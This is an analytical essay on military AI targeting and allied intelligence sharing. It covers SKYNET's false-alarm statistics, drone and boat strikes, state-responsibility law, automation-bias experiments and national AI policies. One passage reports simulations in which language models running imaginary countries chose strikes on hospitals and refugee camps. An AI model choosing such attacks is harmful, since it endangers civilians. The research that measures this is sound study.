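A companion set of slides, published by The Intercept as *SKYNET* (2015), shows what the software looked for. The software used call records from major Pakistani phone companies to find people who travelled from Peshawar to Lahore or Faisalabad and back. It also noted phones that only received calls, had their SIM cards changed often or were frequently off. Analysts then checked which other phones were near the same mast when a traveller arrived, examined those too, and repeated the procedure. The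 slides put a "human in the loop" at the end to evaluate the travel reports and set priorities.

The analysts had only seven known courier phones to learn from. They trained the model on six, hid the seventh among 100,000 random Pakistani phones, and checked how high it scored. They assumed that all the random phones were innocent. If they accepted missing half the couriers, the results were:

| Training data | False alarm rate | In the 100,000 test phones | Projected to 55 million |
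|---|---|---|---|
| Known couriers | 0.18% | 180 | 99,000 |
| Known couriers and extra phones from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 8 | 4,400 |

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* published the larger figure, 0.18 per cent of 55 million. Commentators often quote it without the second row, which describes a much better model. The projection from the second row is uncertain because it rests on only eight phones. If chance had produced five or twelve instead, the projection would be 2,750 or 6,600. The extra training phones came from reports containing the word "courier", and the analysts kept only phones with "interesting" travel patterns, so they were partly training the model to find what they already considered suspicious.

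Even a low false alarm rate produces mostly false alarms when the thing sought is rare. Suppose 200 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers and the model missed half of them. The first version would flag the other 100 along with 99,000 innocent phones, so about one flagged phone in a thousand would be a courier's. With the second version, it would be one in 45. An officer told that the second version wrongly flags only 0.008 per cent of innocent phones might believe nearly every flag, although 44 out of 45 would be false.

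The NSA did not have to follow up every flag, and its analysts looked first at the 500 phones with the highest scores. The agency was already following 21 of them, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track", and it is fair evidence that the model found something. But a phone the agency follows does not necessarily belong to a courier, and the other 479 were still unexplained. Counting phones already being followed could also mislead allies who share leads. If a British analyst began following a phone because the NSA had passed it on, and the NSA then counted that phone as a success, two countries would seem to agree when only one had any evidence.

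The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slides list him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and as an employee of Al Jazeera. Zaidan denied belonging to either group. A reporter who interviews militants makes many of the same journeys as a courier, and the call records don't distinguish the two.

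Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that the data scientist Patrick Ball called the method "ridiculously optimistic". The title goes further than the NSA's slides support. The slides present the results as preliminary, and their legible text doesn't mention strikes. The NSA marked the courier slides as releasable to the Five Eyes, so it was willing to let its closest partners see the method, but it is unknown whether any of them used it.

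### German phone numbers and a British court

German newspapers and broadcasters reported in 2013 that the country's intelligence services had given American agencies the mobile numbers of suspected militants. The reports were sensitive because an American drone had killed a German citizen, Bünyamin Erdogan, in Pakistan in October 2010. In 2013 the federal prosecutor closed the case on his death, concluding that he belonged to an armed group and so was not protected as a civilian.

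The German government told critics that a mobile number was not precise enough to guide a strike, and that its services had sent the numbers on condition that the Americans use them only for intelligence purposes. The first answer is weak. Hannes Federrath, a computer scientist in Hamburg who advised the parliamentary inquiry into the NSA, concluded that a drone with suitable equipment could locate a phone accurately enough from its number. A phone mast gives only a rough position, but the drone's operators still need the number to know which phone to look for. The second answer depends on what "intelligence purposes" means. An American officer could follow a phone for weeks to learn its owner's habits, which is plainly intelligence work, and then give the file to the people who plan strikes.

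Snowden's leaks showed that Germany's foreign intelligence service had helped the NSA monitor European officials. Berlin then halted some of the internet surveillance it carried out at the NSA's request, and resumed cooperation under tighter rules on what the agencies could collect and closer auditing. German officials could impose these terms because Germany's own service did the collecting.

In Britain the dispute reached the courts. In March 2011 an American drone attacked a meeting of elders at Datta Khel in north-western Pakistan and killed about 40 people, including Noor Khan's father. Khan's lawyers relied on press reports that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, supplied locations for American strikes. They argued that a GCHQ officer who did so might be guilty of assisting murder, because the CIA staff who carried out strikes in Pakistan were not lawful combatants in a war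 between states. They asked the court to declare what the law was and did not seek to prosecute anyone.

The High Court refused to hear the full claim in December 2012, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in January 2014. The appeal judges reasoned that ruling on the British officer would require them to condemn the conduct of the United States, which English courts do not do except in special circumstances. The government never confirmed or denied that it passed on locations. Khan's case therefore did not settle whether sharing them was lawful. The Yemeni relatives who later sued over Ramstein did obtain a test for when a German court could intervene.

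### When does helping become a breach?

The general rule on assistance between states is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The International Court of Justice has accepted the rule as customary law. A state that helps another commit an unlawful act shares responsibility if the help contributes to the act, the same obligation binds both states, and the helper knows the circumstances that make the act unlawful.

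Lawyers disagree about the last condition. The Commission's commentary requires the helper to give its aid with a view to facilitating the wrongful act. Michael Schmitt, Marko Milanovic and Ryan Goodman take a broader view in *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*, a November 2025 Just Security article written about American strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. They argue that a government is responsible if it sends intelligence knowing that its partner intends unlawful strikes and that the intelligence will help. They add that under human rights law, consciously running the risk might be enough, though they concede that this is unsettled.

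The argument is strongest for a narrow stream of intelligence, the positions of suspected drug boats. By then the United States had carried out about 20 strikes on such boats and had announced more, so a country that reported a boat's position to Washington could hardly claim to be surprised if a strike followed.

A ban on knowingly assisting unlawful strikes is hard to apply to routine intelligence sharing. Suppose an ally sends a partner 10,000 phone locations a month. The partner uses 20 of them in strikes, and two of those strikes are unlawful. The ally knows that some misuse is likely but cannot tell which two locations to withhold, and stopping the whole stream would also end the warnings it gets in return. The partner may also have a defensible legal view of its own. Germany's Constitutional Court gave such views considerable latitude in its Ramstein ruling. If a government has been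 advised that its ally's reading of the law is tenable, it does not "know" in any ordinary sense that a strike is unlawful.

Withholding intelligence can also harm civilians. An ally that stops sending phone data may withhold the only record showing that a family lives above a targeted workshop. Sharing the data with conditions on its use would protect the family better, if the partner kept to them. Schmitt, Milanovic and Goodman doubt that assurances from Washington would reduce the legal risk much, at least for the boat strikes, and they are persuasive on that narrow case. For ordinary military cooperation, where most strikes are probably lawful, setting conditions and requiring regular reports on how the partner used the material seems more sensible than stopping completely.

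### Hawija: acting on a partner's intelligence

The Netherlands had the opposite problem in Iraq, where its own aircraft dropped a bomb using intelligence its partners supplied. On the night of 2 June 2015 a Dutch F-16 attacked a workshop in Hawija where Islamic State built car bombs. The explosives stored there blew up and wrecked the surrounding district. Researchers from Utrecht University and the peace organisations PAX and Al-Ghad later counted at least 85 civilian deaths.

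The planners had expected to cause no civilian harm. The American method that coalition staff used to estimate such harm does not model secondary explosions, because nobody can reliably predict them. The estimate therefore left out the greatest danger of striking a building full of explosives. Many of the people who died had fled fighting elsewhere and were living near the workshop.

Under a national caveat, a Dutch officer at the coalition's air headquarters held a "red card", the power to refuse any target for Dutch aircraft. But he had to judge each target from a file that others had compiled, and the veto was of little use when he had no reason to doubt the file. In January 2025 a commission led by the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager found that the Netherlands had depended heavily on American intelligence and had lacked the means to judge it independently. It also criticised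 how the ministry had informed parliament. The public learned of the Dutch role only in 2019, from journalists.

Article 16 does not help much here, because the Dutch state carried out the attack itself and was responsible for its own precautions. It was required to take only those that were feasible, and it is debatable what was feasible for a small country that could not see the evidence behind its partner's assessment. An officer with only a software score would be in an even worse position.

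### The boat strikes of 2025

In September 2025 the United States began attacking boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific that it said were carrying drugs. Until then, its Coast Guard had stopped such boats, arrested the crews and seized the cargo, often with help from allies who reported to a joint task force in Florida. President Trump's administration argued that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and could kill their members as enemy combatants. Most legal experts who have commented reject this argument because the cartels were not fighting a war against the United States.

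Four partners reportedly restricted what they shared. Their limits differed, as did the evidence for them.

On 11 November, CNN's *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025) cited unnamed sources who said Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats with the United States more than a month earlier, because it believed the US strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit. Britain never confirmed the pause. Its High Commission in Trinidad and Tobago declined to comment on intelligence and called the United States "our closest ally" (Guardian Media, *UK High Commission silent on CNN intelligence report*).

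Bertrand's sources said Canada kept working with the Coast Guard but told Washington it did not want its intelligence used to find boats for lethal strikes. Publicly, a defence spokesperson said only that Canadian activities were "separate and distinct" from the strikes.

In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services said they now shared less with the United States (DutchNews.nl, *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US*, 2025). They gave general reasons, including the politicisation of intelligence, so their remarks are weak evidence of a limit aimed at the US boat strikes. Better evidence came in January 2026, when the defence ministry withdrew a naval ship from the joint anti-drug mission and the minister said the Netherlands would not send one to missions that used military force outside Dutch jurisdiction (DutchNews.nl, 2026). The United States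 operates anti-drug aircraft from Curaçao and Aruba, two Caribbean islands in the Dutch kingdom, under agreements from 2000 and 2001.

On 11 November, Colombian President Gustavo Petro ordered his security agencies to suspend communications with their American counterparts until the strikes ended. Two days later a minister said the American agencies would continue working with Colombian intelligence, according to bne IntelliNews' *Colombia backtracks on intelligence sharing suspension with US*. By the end of the month the intelligence chief, Jorge Lemus, called cooperation "completely fluid" and said "We continue exactly as before" (TRT World's *Colombia operates 'hand in hand' with CIA despite disputes* (2025)). Breaking off would have put cooperation worth about $400 million a year at risk, according to bne IntelliNews' *Colombia suspends security intelligence ties with US over Caribbean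 operations*.

The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the report about Britain a "false story" and said that nothing had happened to impede the operation, as quoted in gCaptain's *Rubio dismisses criticism of U.S. Caribbean strikes at G7 meeting*. His second statement could be true even if his first was not, because Washington may have lost British intelligence that it did not need. Members of Congress could not easily find out what had happened. On 20 November two senior House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025) wrote to the director of national intelligence to ask whether the reports about Britain, Colombia and the Netherlands were accurate.

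WOLA (2025), an American human rights group that considers the strikes unlawful and keeps a running list of them, had counted 70 strikes and 249 deaths by 30 November 2026. Fifty of the strikes came after CNN's report. If Britain stopped sharing intelligence before mid-October 2025, as CNN's sources said, 66 came after it stopped. Another strike killed two people on 5 December 2026, according to the US military's Southern Command, quoted in Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026).

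The longest gap in the campaign, from late June to late August 2026, followed two earthquakes in Venezuela, and nobody has linked it to an ally's refusal. The partners' limits may have made the search for boats slower or less accurate, but a list of strikes would not show this because it leaves out boats that were never found.

Pressure also came from inside the U.S. government. Bertrand reports that the admiral in charge of Southern Command offered to resign after questioning whether the strikes were legal. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of whether the military had followed the six-phase targeting cycle. The review does not cover whether the strikes were lawful (Toropin and Barrow (2026), in *U.S. strikes a vessel in the eastern Pacific*), and a campaign can follow all six phases and still strike people whom the law protects.

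The Dutch cabinet accepted Washington's promise not to use intelligence from the joint task force in the separate US strike operation, and relayed that promise to parliament, according to The Peoples Tribune's *Dutch MPs To Examine Rising Caribbean Tensions And Risks For The Kingdom*. The cabinet did not say how it could check whether Washington was keeping the promise.

Britain's position had another gap, because a limit on data does not cover a British officer working in an American operations room. Action on Armed Violence's *UK military personnel served on US warships in Caribbean* reported in August 2026 that Royal Navy personnel had been on American ships in the region between 1 September and 22 December 2025. The defence ministry refused to say how many there were, what they did or which ships they were on. This does not show that any of them took part in a strike, and a minister told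 the House of Lords that Britain was not involved. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the Media* (2015) noted newspaper reports that three Royal Navy pilots embedded with US forces had taken part in American air strikes in Syria before Parliament had approved British strikes there.

### What a refusal changes

Suppose a coalition assigns one ally 100 targets to strike in a month. The ally's lawyers refuse 15 because they doubt the evidence, and the headquarters gives those 15 to a partner with looser rules, which strikes them all. The ally has kept its own rules by striking only the other 85, but the coalition has still struck all 100 targets, so the refusal changed only who attacked those 15.

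Small changes to the example produce a different total:

| What happens to the 15 refused targets | Partner strikes | Coalition total |
|---|---|---|
| Partner has its own aircraft and intelligence | 15 | 100 |
| Six depend on the ally's intelligence, which it withholds | 9 | 94 |
| Four move away while the headquarters reassigns them | 11 | 96 |
| Ally sends its reasons, and the partner agrees about five | 10 | 95 |

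The second row is what Britain reportedly tried. Its effect depends on how much the ally supplied and how short of targets the partner is. If Southern Command wanted to strike one boat a week and could find five, losing British help with one of them wouldn't reduce the number of strikes, because it could attack a different boat. If it could find only one boat a week, and half of those came from British reports, the same refusal would halve the number of strikes. WOLA's figures don't show which case was closer to the truth.

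This fits the prediction of divergence better than that of tightening. Each ally applied its own standard to its own ships or information, and the strongest partner went on as before. The refusals still protected the allies from legal responsibility, and they are evidence that several governments still regard killing suspected smugglers as unlawful. Britain weakened that signal by saying nothing in public, because a partner can dismiss as false an objection it hears only through anonymous sources.

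Software that assigns targets automatically would make the case in the first row more common, because it could find another aircraft in seconds without anyone needing to ask why the first country had refused. It could also help with the case in the last row if it kept each refusal attached to the target and showed the next officer the reason above the score.

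## Experiments and surveys on how people treat machine recommendations

A shared tool can spread its maker's norms only if its users follow its recommendations. Officers who accept a ranking adopt the threshold behind it, while those who distrust it fall back on their own training. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is better than one's own judgement. Experiments with soldiers have so far found less automation bias than critics of AI targeting expect, but under conditions much milder than those of war.

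### West Point cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians from nine countries. The civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

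The main comparison uses the easier rounds in which the advice came from AI, because there a careful person could see the correct answer.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

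After adjusting for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI (third row), the cadets were still less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice.

The last row is probably not strong evidence of algorithm aversion. The cadets faced about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516, so it must cover nearly all of them. That would include rounds in which the software confirmed the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct first answer would then count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and her co-authors concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

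They suspect that military training explains the cadets' better results but say they cannot prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. The cadets were also volunteers who earned a small course credit. Their course director emailed 529 cadets, and 236 took part.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in training. The description made little difference to civilians. The cadets never saw any test results, so a one-sentence description alone nearly doubled how often they switched. An ally that cannot inspect a partner's software will often have only a similar assurance from the supplier or a certificate.

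### Nine publics and a curve

The civilians came from an earlier and much larger experiment. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gave the same task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to judge it about right.

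The results roughly fit. The estimated chance that someone would switch after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent in the middle of the range and 16 per cent at the top. Switching was not always a mistake, since the advice was often right. The researchers also measured people's background without changing it, so the curve does not prove that teaching someone about AI would move them along it. If it did, a short course on targeting software could make officers more trusting, and only longer training would make them more critical.

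Horowitz and Kahn adjusted their estimates for country but reported pooled rates, so their results do not show whether French respondents followed the machine more often than Japanese ones. The 2018 poll that Lin-Greenberg cites found wide gaps between allied publics, but it asked about attitudes, and people who say they distrust AI may still follow it when they have seven seconds to decide. In a survey of many countries, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) linked acceptance of AI to a country's political regime. Most American allies are democracies, so regime probably separates them from one another less than from China or Russia.

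### Soldiers with a targeting tool

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky describes what is evidently the same research, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but the gap disappeared when the researchers gave them more detail.

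That last result could be good or bad for civilians. According to the abstract, explanations led people to evaluate the software's advice more thoughtfully. But they also removed a reluctance that had slowed people's approval of AI-nominated strikes. That reluctance is a prejudice if the explanation is sound and a safeguard if it is persuasive but wrong. Neither account shows which happens more often. The finding is also hard to reconcile with press reports of very short reviews in Gaza, unless orders and workload set the pace there and trust mattered little.

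Shereshevsky calls this a single study with clear limitations, and he worries more about the number of targets. In his example, a human process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. Suppose officers approved 80 per cent of the human-generated targets and only 20 per cent of the AI-generated ones. They would approve 80 strikes a year from the human process and 3,650 from the AI system. Officers who distrust a tool can therefore still strike far more targets with it if it produces enough of them.

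In an Australian study, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers film clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops. Each trainee controlled a remote gun with a mouse and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels imitating image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. In one set of clips, whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera had a large effect on how often trainees decided correctly. The labels had no statistically significant effect, whether they were right or wrong.

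The result is better evidence about a gunner with a camera than about a targeting cell, because the trainees could see the stranger for themselves, while an officer looking at a map pin and a score has nothing comparable to check. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, and a study of 81 people could miss a moderate effect.

### What senior officers say they trust

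Surveys can reach more senior people than most experiments do. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the American military draws its generals and admirals. He used a conjoint survey, which varies several features of a scenario at once to estimate the effect of each. Every officer read nine descriptions of an AI system in a large war and rated their trust in it. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

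Officers' trust in AI was 0.11 higher when the system had maximum rather than moderate precision, and 0.07 higher for intelligence collection than for strikes. They also trusted AI more if a human kept some control and if international rules governed its use. These differences are modest, but they suggest that rules may encourage use as well as restrain it. If an alliance agreed on a strict standard for targeting software, its officers might be more willing to rely on the software.

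Lushenko also cites a 2025 study in which senior British officers drew on largely the same considerations. This is some evidence that officers in closely allied forces think alike about AI, although American and British officers train and serve together more than most. Lushenko's earlier article, *Trust but verify* (2024), reported that American service members were doubtful overall about working with AI against an opponent of similar strength.

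### When the adviser is a language model

People's reactions matter more if the advice itself differs from one ally to the next. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three language models, since superseded, run imaginary countries in an air war. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model. In each simulation, one model controlled all six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps, and on "dual-use" sites such as railway stations and power plants, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

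| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The expected harm from the models' choices also rose as the fighting went on. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll based on past attacks, and the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

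To look for regional bias, he set the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Location made little difference to civilian strikes but some difference to dual-use strikes. Gemini-2.5 chose 1.82 times as many dual-use strikes in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and LLaMA-3.1 chose about 1.5 times as many in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. With only ten simulations for each model in each region, the test could easily have missed smaller biases.

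Drinkall concludes that choosing a model amounts to choosing a level of legal and moral risk. Two allied headquarters with the same data and rules of engagement could therefore receive target lists with different risks to civilians because their governments had bought different models, even though neither government had decided to be more permissive. The difference could even arise inside one system, since NATO's Maven can run models from several companies.

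An officer would probably remove a hospital from the target list, whichever model proposed it. Dual-use sites are harder to catch. The three models proposed them at similar rates, with no statistically significant differences. If two allies' models both recommend bombing a railway station, their agreement may only reflect a shared tendency to propose such sites, as can happen with two models trained on the same images.

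These simulations are a warning about what to test, but they cannot predict how a military product would behave. Half of the 30 available actions were attacks, which may have encouraged violence, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison. He also never put different models on the same side, which is the situation allies would face. A defence ministry could test this cheaply by giving each ally's model the same file of 200 possible targets and counting the disagreements.

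### What the laboratory leaves out

Most of the participants were students or civilians, and the West Point cadets were about 22 years old. A colonel with twenty years' service may check recommendations more carefully, or may have learned to rely on staff and systems that are usually right. The Israeli experiments address this limitation best because they included more than 2,000 military personnel.

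The survey involved almost no fatigue. The typical cadet finished it in 12 minutes, whereas an officer in a major war might be reviewing her three-hundredth target of the shift. The cadets also had no commander pressing them for more targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures direct staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the errors come from the organisation. An experiment on individual bias would not detect them.

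The advice was also wrong unusually often, about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. A targeting system that is right 97 times in 100 may therefore be harder to supervise than the one in the experiment. The cadets judged only aircraft shown on the screen, so the study could not measure how people react when software misses something, such as a family in the building next door.

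Nobody died from a wrong answer in these experiments, and it is hard to say which way that biases the results. Officers might be more careful than students because they fear killing civilians, or less careful because they fear an incoming missile. In real incidents, crews have relied on machines both too little and too much. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew overrode it and shot the aircraft down. Bode lists this case along with the friendly-fire incidents of 2003, which Horowitz and Kahn blame partly on the identification systems of American Patriot batteries and on an established practice of favouring the automatic settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study of incidents with cars, airliners and air defences, found that even knowledgeable users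 can make obvious errors.

### An experiment on allied advice

None of these studies compares recommendations from an officer's own service with recommendations from an ally. Lushenko comes closest, because his scenarios named another country that used AI, such as France, Turkey or China, but the system his officers rated always belonged to the US Army. The Australian essay's claim that commanders adopt the standard built into a partner's tool therefore remains untested.

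An experiment could test it with officers from two allied countries. Each officer would review the same 40 possible targets with the same evidence, helped by the same software. The researchers would vary two things at random:

- **The label.** Half the officers would learn that their own service made the software, and half that the ally did.
- **The setting.** Fifteen of the targets would have thin evidence. On the strict setting, the software would advise against striking them, and on the loose setting it would recommend it.

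Ten more targets would be planted errors: protected buildings that the software recommends on either setting. The other fifteen would be sound. Every officer would then judge ten new targets without any software.

The main outcome would be the share of planted errors that officers approve. The West Point results suggest a starting rate of about 8 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 12 per cent, researchers would need about 880 independent decisions under each label. Decisions by the same officer tend to be similar, so ten from one officer might count as only three or four independent ones. The study would therefore need about 250 officers for each label, or 500 in all. The same 500 could also be used to compare the strict setting with the loose one. Testing whether the loose setting has more influence under the ally's name would take about 2,000 officers, if that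 difference were also four percentage points.

The ten targets without software would show whether the tool had changed the officers' own standards. If those who had used the loose setting kept approving targets on thin evidence, under either label, they would have picked up a norm from the software. If officers approved more errors under the ally's label, perhaps because they assumed that the ally had already checked, that would support the loosening prediction. If they approved fewer, distrust of foreign software would be making them more cautious, which fits divergence better. NATO could run the test on the last night of a headquarters exercise, when the staff are tired and the commander is asking for more targets.

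## Government commitments and conduct since the wars in Gaza and Iran

How carefully officers check targeting recommendations depends partly on what their governments require. NATO and several allied governments have published policies on military AI since 2021, and most NATO members have endorsed international declarations on it. Israel and the United States used targeting software in large air campaigns during the same period, so researchers can compare these commitments with some of the conduct.

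### Four policies on human judgement

The U.S. Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Its central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", while NATO, Britain and Australia use different wording.

| Policy | Wording on the human role | Does it cover decision support? |
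|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Not clearly; it governs weapon systems |
| NATO's principles of responsible use (2021, revised 2024) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Yes, along with other AI applications |
| Britain's JSP 936 (2024) | "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" | Yes, by name |
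| Australia's policy settings (2026) | Human judgement and accountability are "central" | Yes, along with all other AI for warfighting |

None of these phrases specifies how long a review must take, what rank must give approval or what standard of evidence applies. In 2021, NATO took its promise of "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from the Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles.

The American directive has the narrowest scope. It covers missiles that look for their own targets after launch, and functions inside a weapon that find targets and show them to the operator. Maven passes a list to staff and launches nothing, so it is hard to call it a weapon system. The boundary is harder to draw when software sends coordinates straight to a gun, as Britain's Digital Targeting Web might.

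Britain's rules are the most specific. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to software that recognises objects in surveillance images and to tools that help staff choose a course of action. Two of its paragraphs bear directly on targeting. One requires anyone who uses AI to make a document or image to say so on it. The other covers software that advises an operator. Staff should identify other sources of information and their origins, so they can tell how much the software is influencing the decision.

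JSP 936 reserves "must" for compulsory steps, so the label on the image is an obligation, while the second source, a "should", is only good practice. The ministry's covering note also describes the rules as an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet comply are to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

The label could help allies more than the ministry may have intended. An allied captain who read a British report of "regular night deliveries" at a warehouse would know that software had helped produce it, provided the label stayed attached when the report was transferred to his own system.

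The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires every AI capability to have an "Accountable Officer". The policy's examples are people who manage, sponsor or design equipment, so the officer named for a targeting tool may be an official in Canberra. Like all officials, the commander who approves the strike remains accountable for his own decision. The policy also requires that people be able to trace how a system's inputs relate to its outputs, which may be difficult with a model that an ally owns. The policy does not apply to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, which has its own AI framework.

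The captain in the warehouse case, who approved a strike in 90 seconds based on a score and one intercept, would probably comply with all four policies. He used his judgement, he is responsible for the result, and the intercept counts as a source besides the score. A lawyer might argue that his control was not "meaningful", but the term does not settle whether it was.

One defence of this vagueness is that a general policy cannot list every case, and a gun that is firing needs a different amount of review from a food store that is a doubtful target. Operational orders can add detail, but they are usually secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether allies that use different phrases review targets differently, or whether allies that use the same phrase review them alike.

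### American policy in 2026

The Pentagon changed direction in several documents during 2026. Its AI strategy of 9 January mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. It also contains the "any lawful use" standard over which the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out a month later.

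In April the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine but did not publish it. According to Bloomberg, which saw internal documents, the earlier rules assume that a person starts each action, while the new text envisages systems in which AI starts some steps itself and a person supervises (cited in Amoussou, 2026, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*). A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders still decide on every use of force.

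Both statements can be true. An analyst today might notice a possible launcher, ask for a drone to look at it and open a target file. Under the new approach, software might do all of that before anyone at the headquarters had seen the launcher. The commander still approves or refuses the strike, but earlier in the cycle the staff's job changes from starting each step to stopping the ones they think are wrong, and any step that nobody stops on a busy shift goes ahead.

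On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by decision-support systems' recommendations. He also asked whether anyone had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

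Some people who know the directive well are less worried. Michael Horowitz, who led work on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, and that Congress could usefully write into law that humans decide on the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* welcomed the update as a chance to tighten definitions, since different groups use "autonomous weapons" to mean different things.

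Decision support gets more attention in Congress than in the directive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports on a proposal in the House defence bill that would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on force, including target development and the choice of weapon. A Senate panel also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The United States has no rule aimed specifically at software like Maven, and the House wording would create one if it became law.

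### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States had earlier led the effort to write international principles, launching the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 governments eventually joined. The declaration is not legally binding. It covers all military AI, including decision support, and asks governments to train users not to trust the software too readily. Members held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but the process stopped when the administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security.

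The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit produced a document that governments could endorse. The endorsement counts for the first two summits come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

| Summit | Document | Endorsing governments | United States | China |
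|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

Just Security reports that China rejected the Seoul document mainly because of its language on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The text in Spain left out a recommendation for a binding agreement on that subject, but China did not endorse that text either.

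Nearly a third of all states endorsed the Seoul document. Finnemore and Sikkink think norms tend to reach a tipping point at about a third, which is now about 64 states. The 2026 document fell well short of that. The drop overstates the loss of support, because governments that endorsed in 2024 did not withdraw by staying out in 2026, and five more governments joined the 2026 list between late February and July. The American absence is more serious, because an agreement among allies on AI targeting has limited effect without the country that supplies much of the software.

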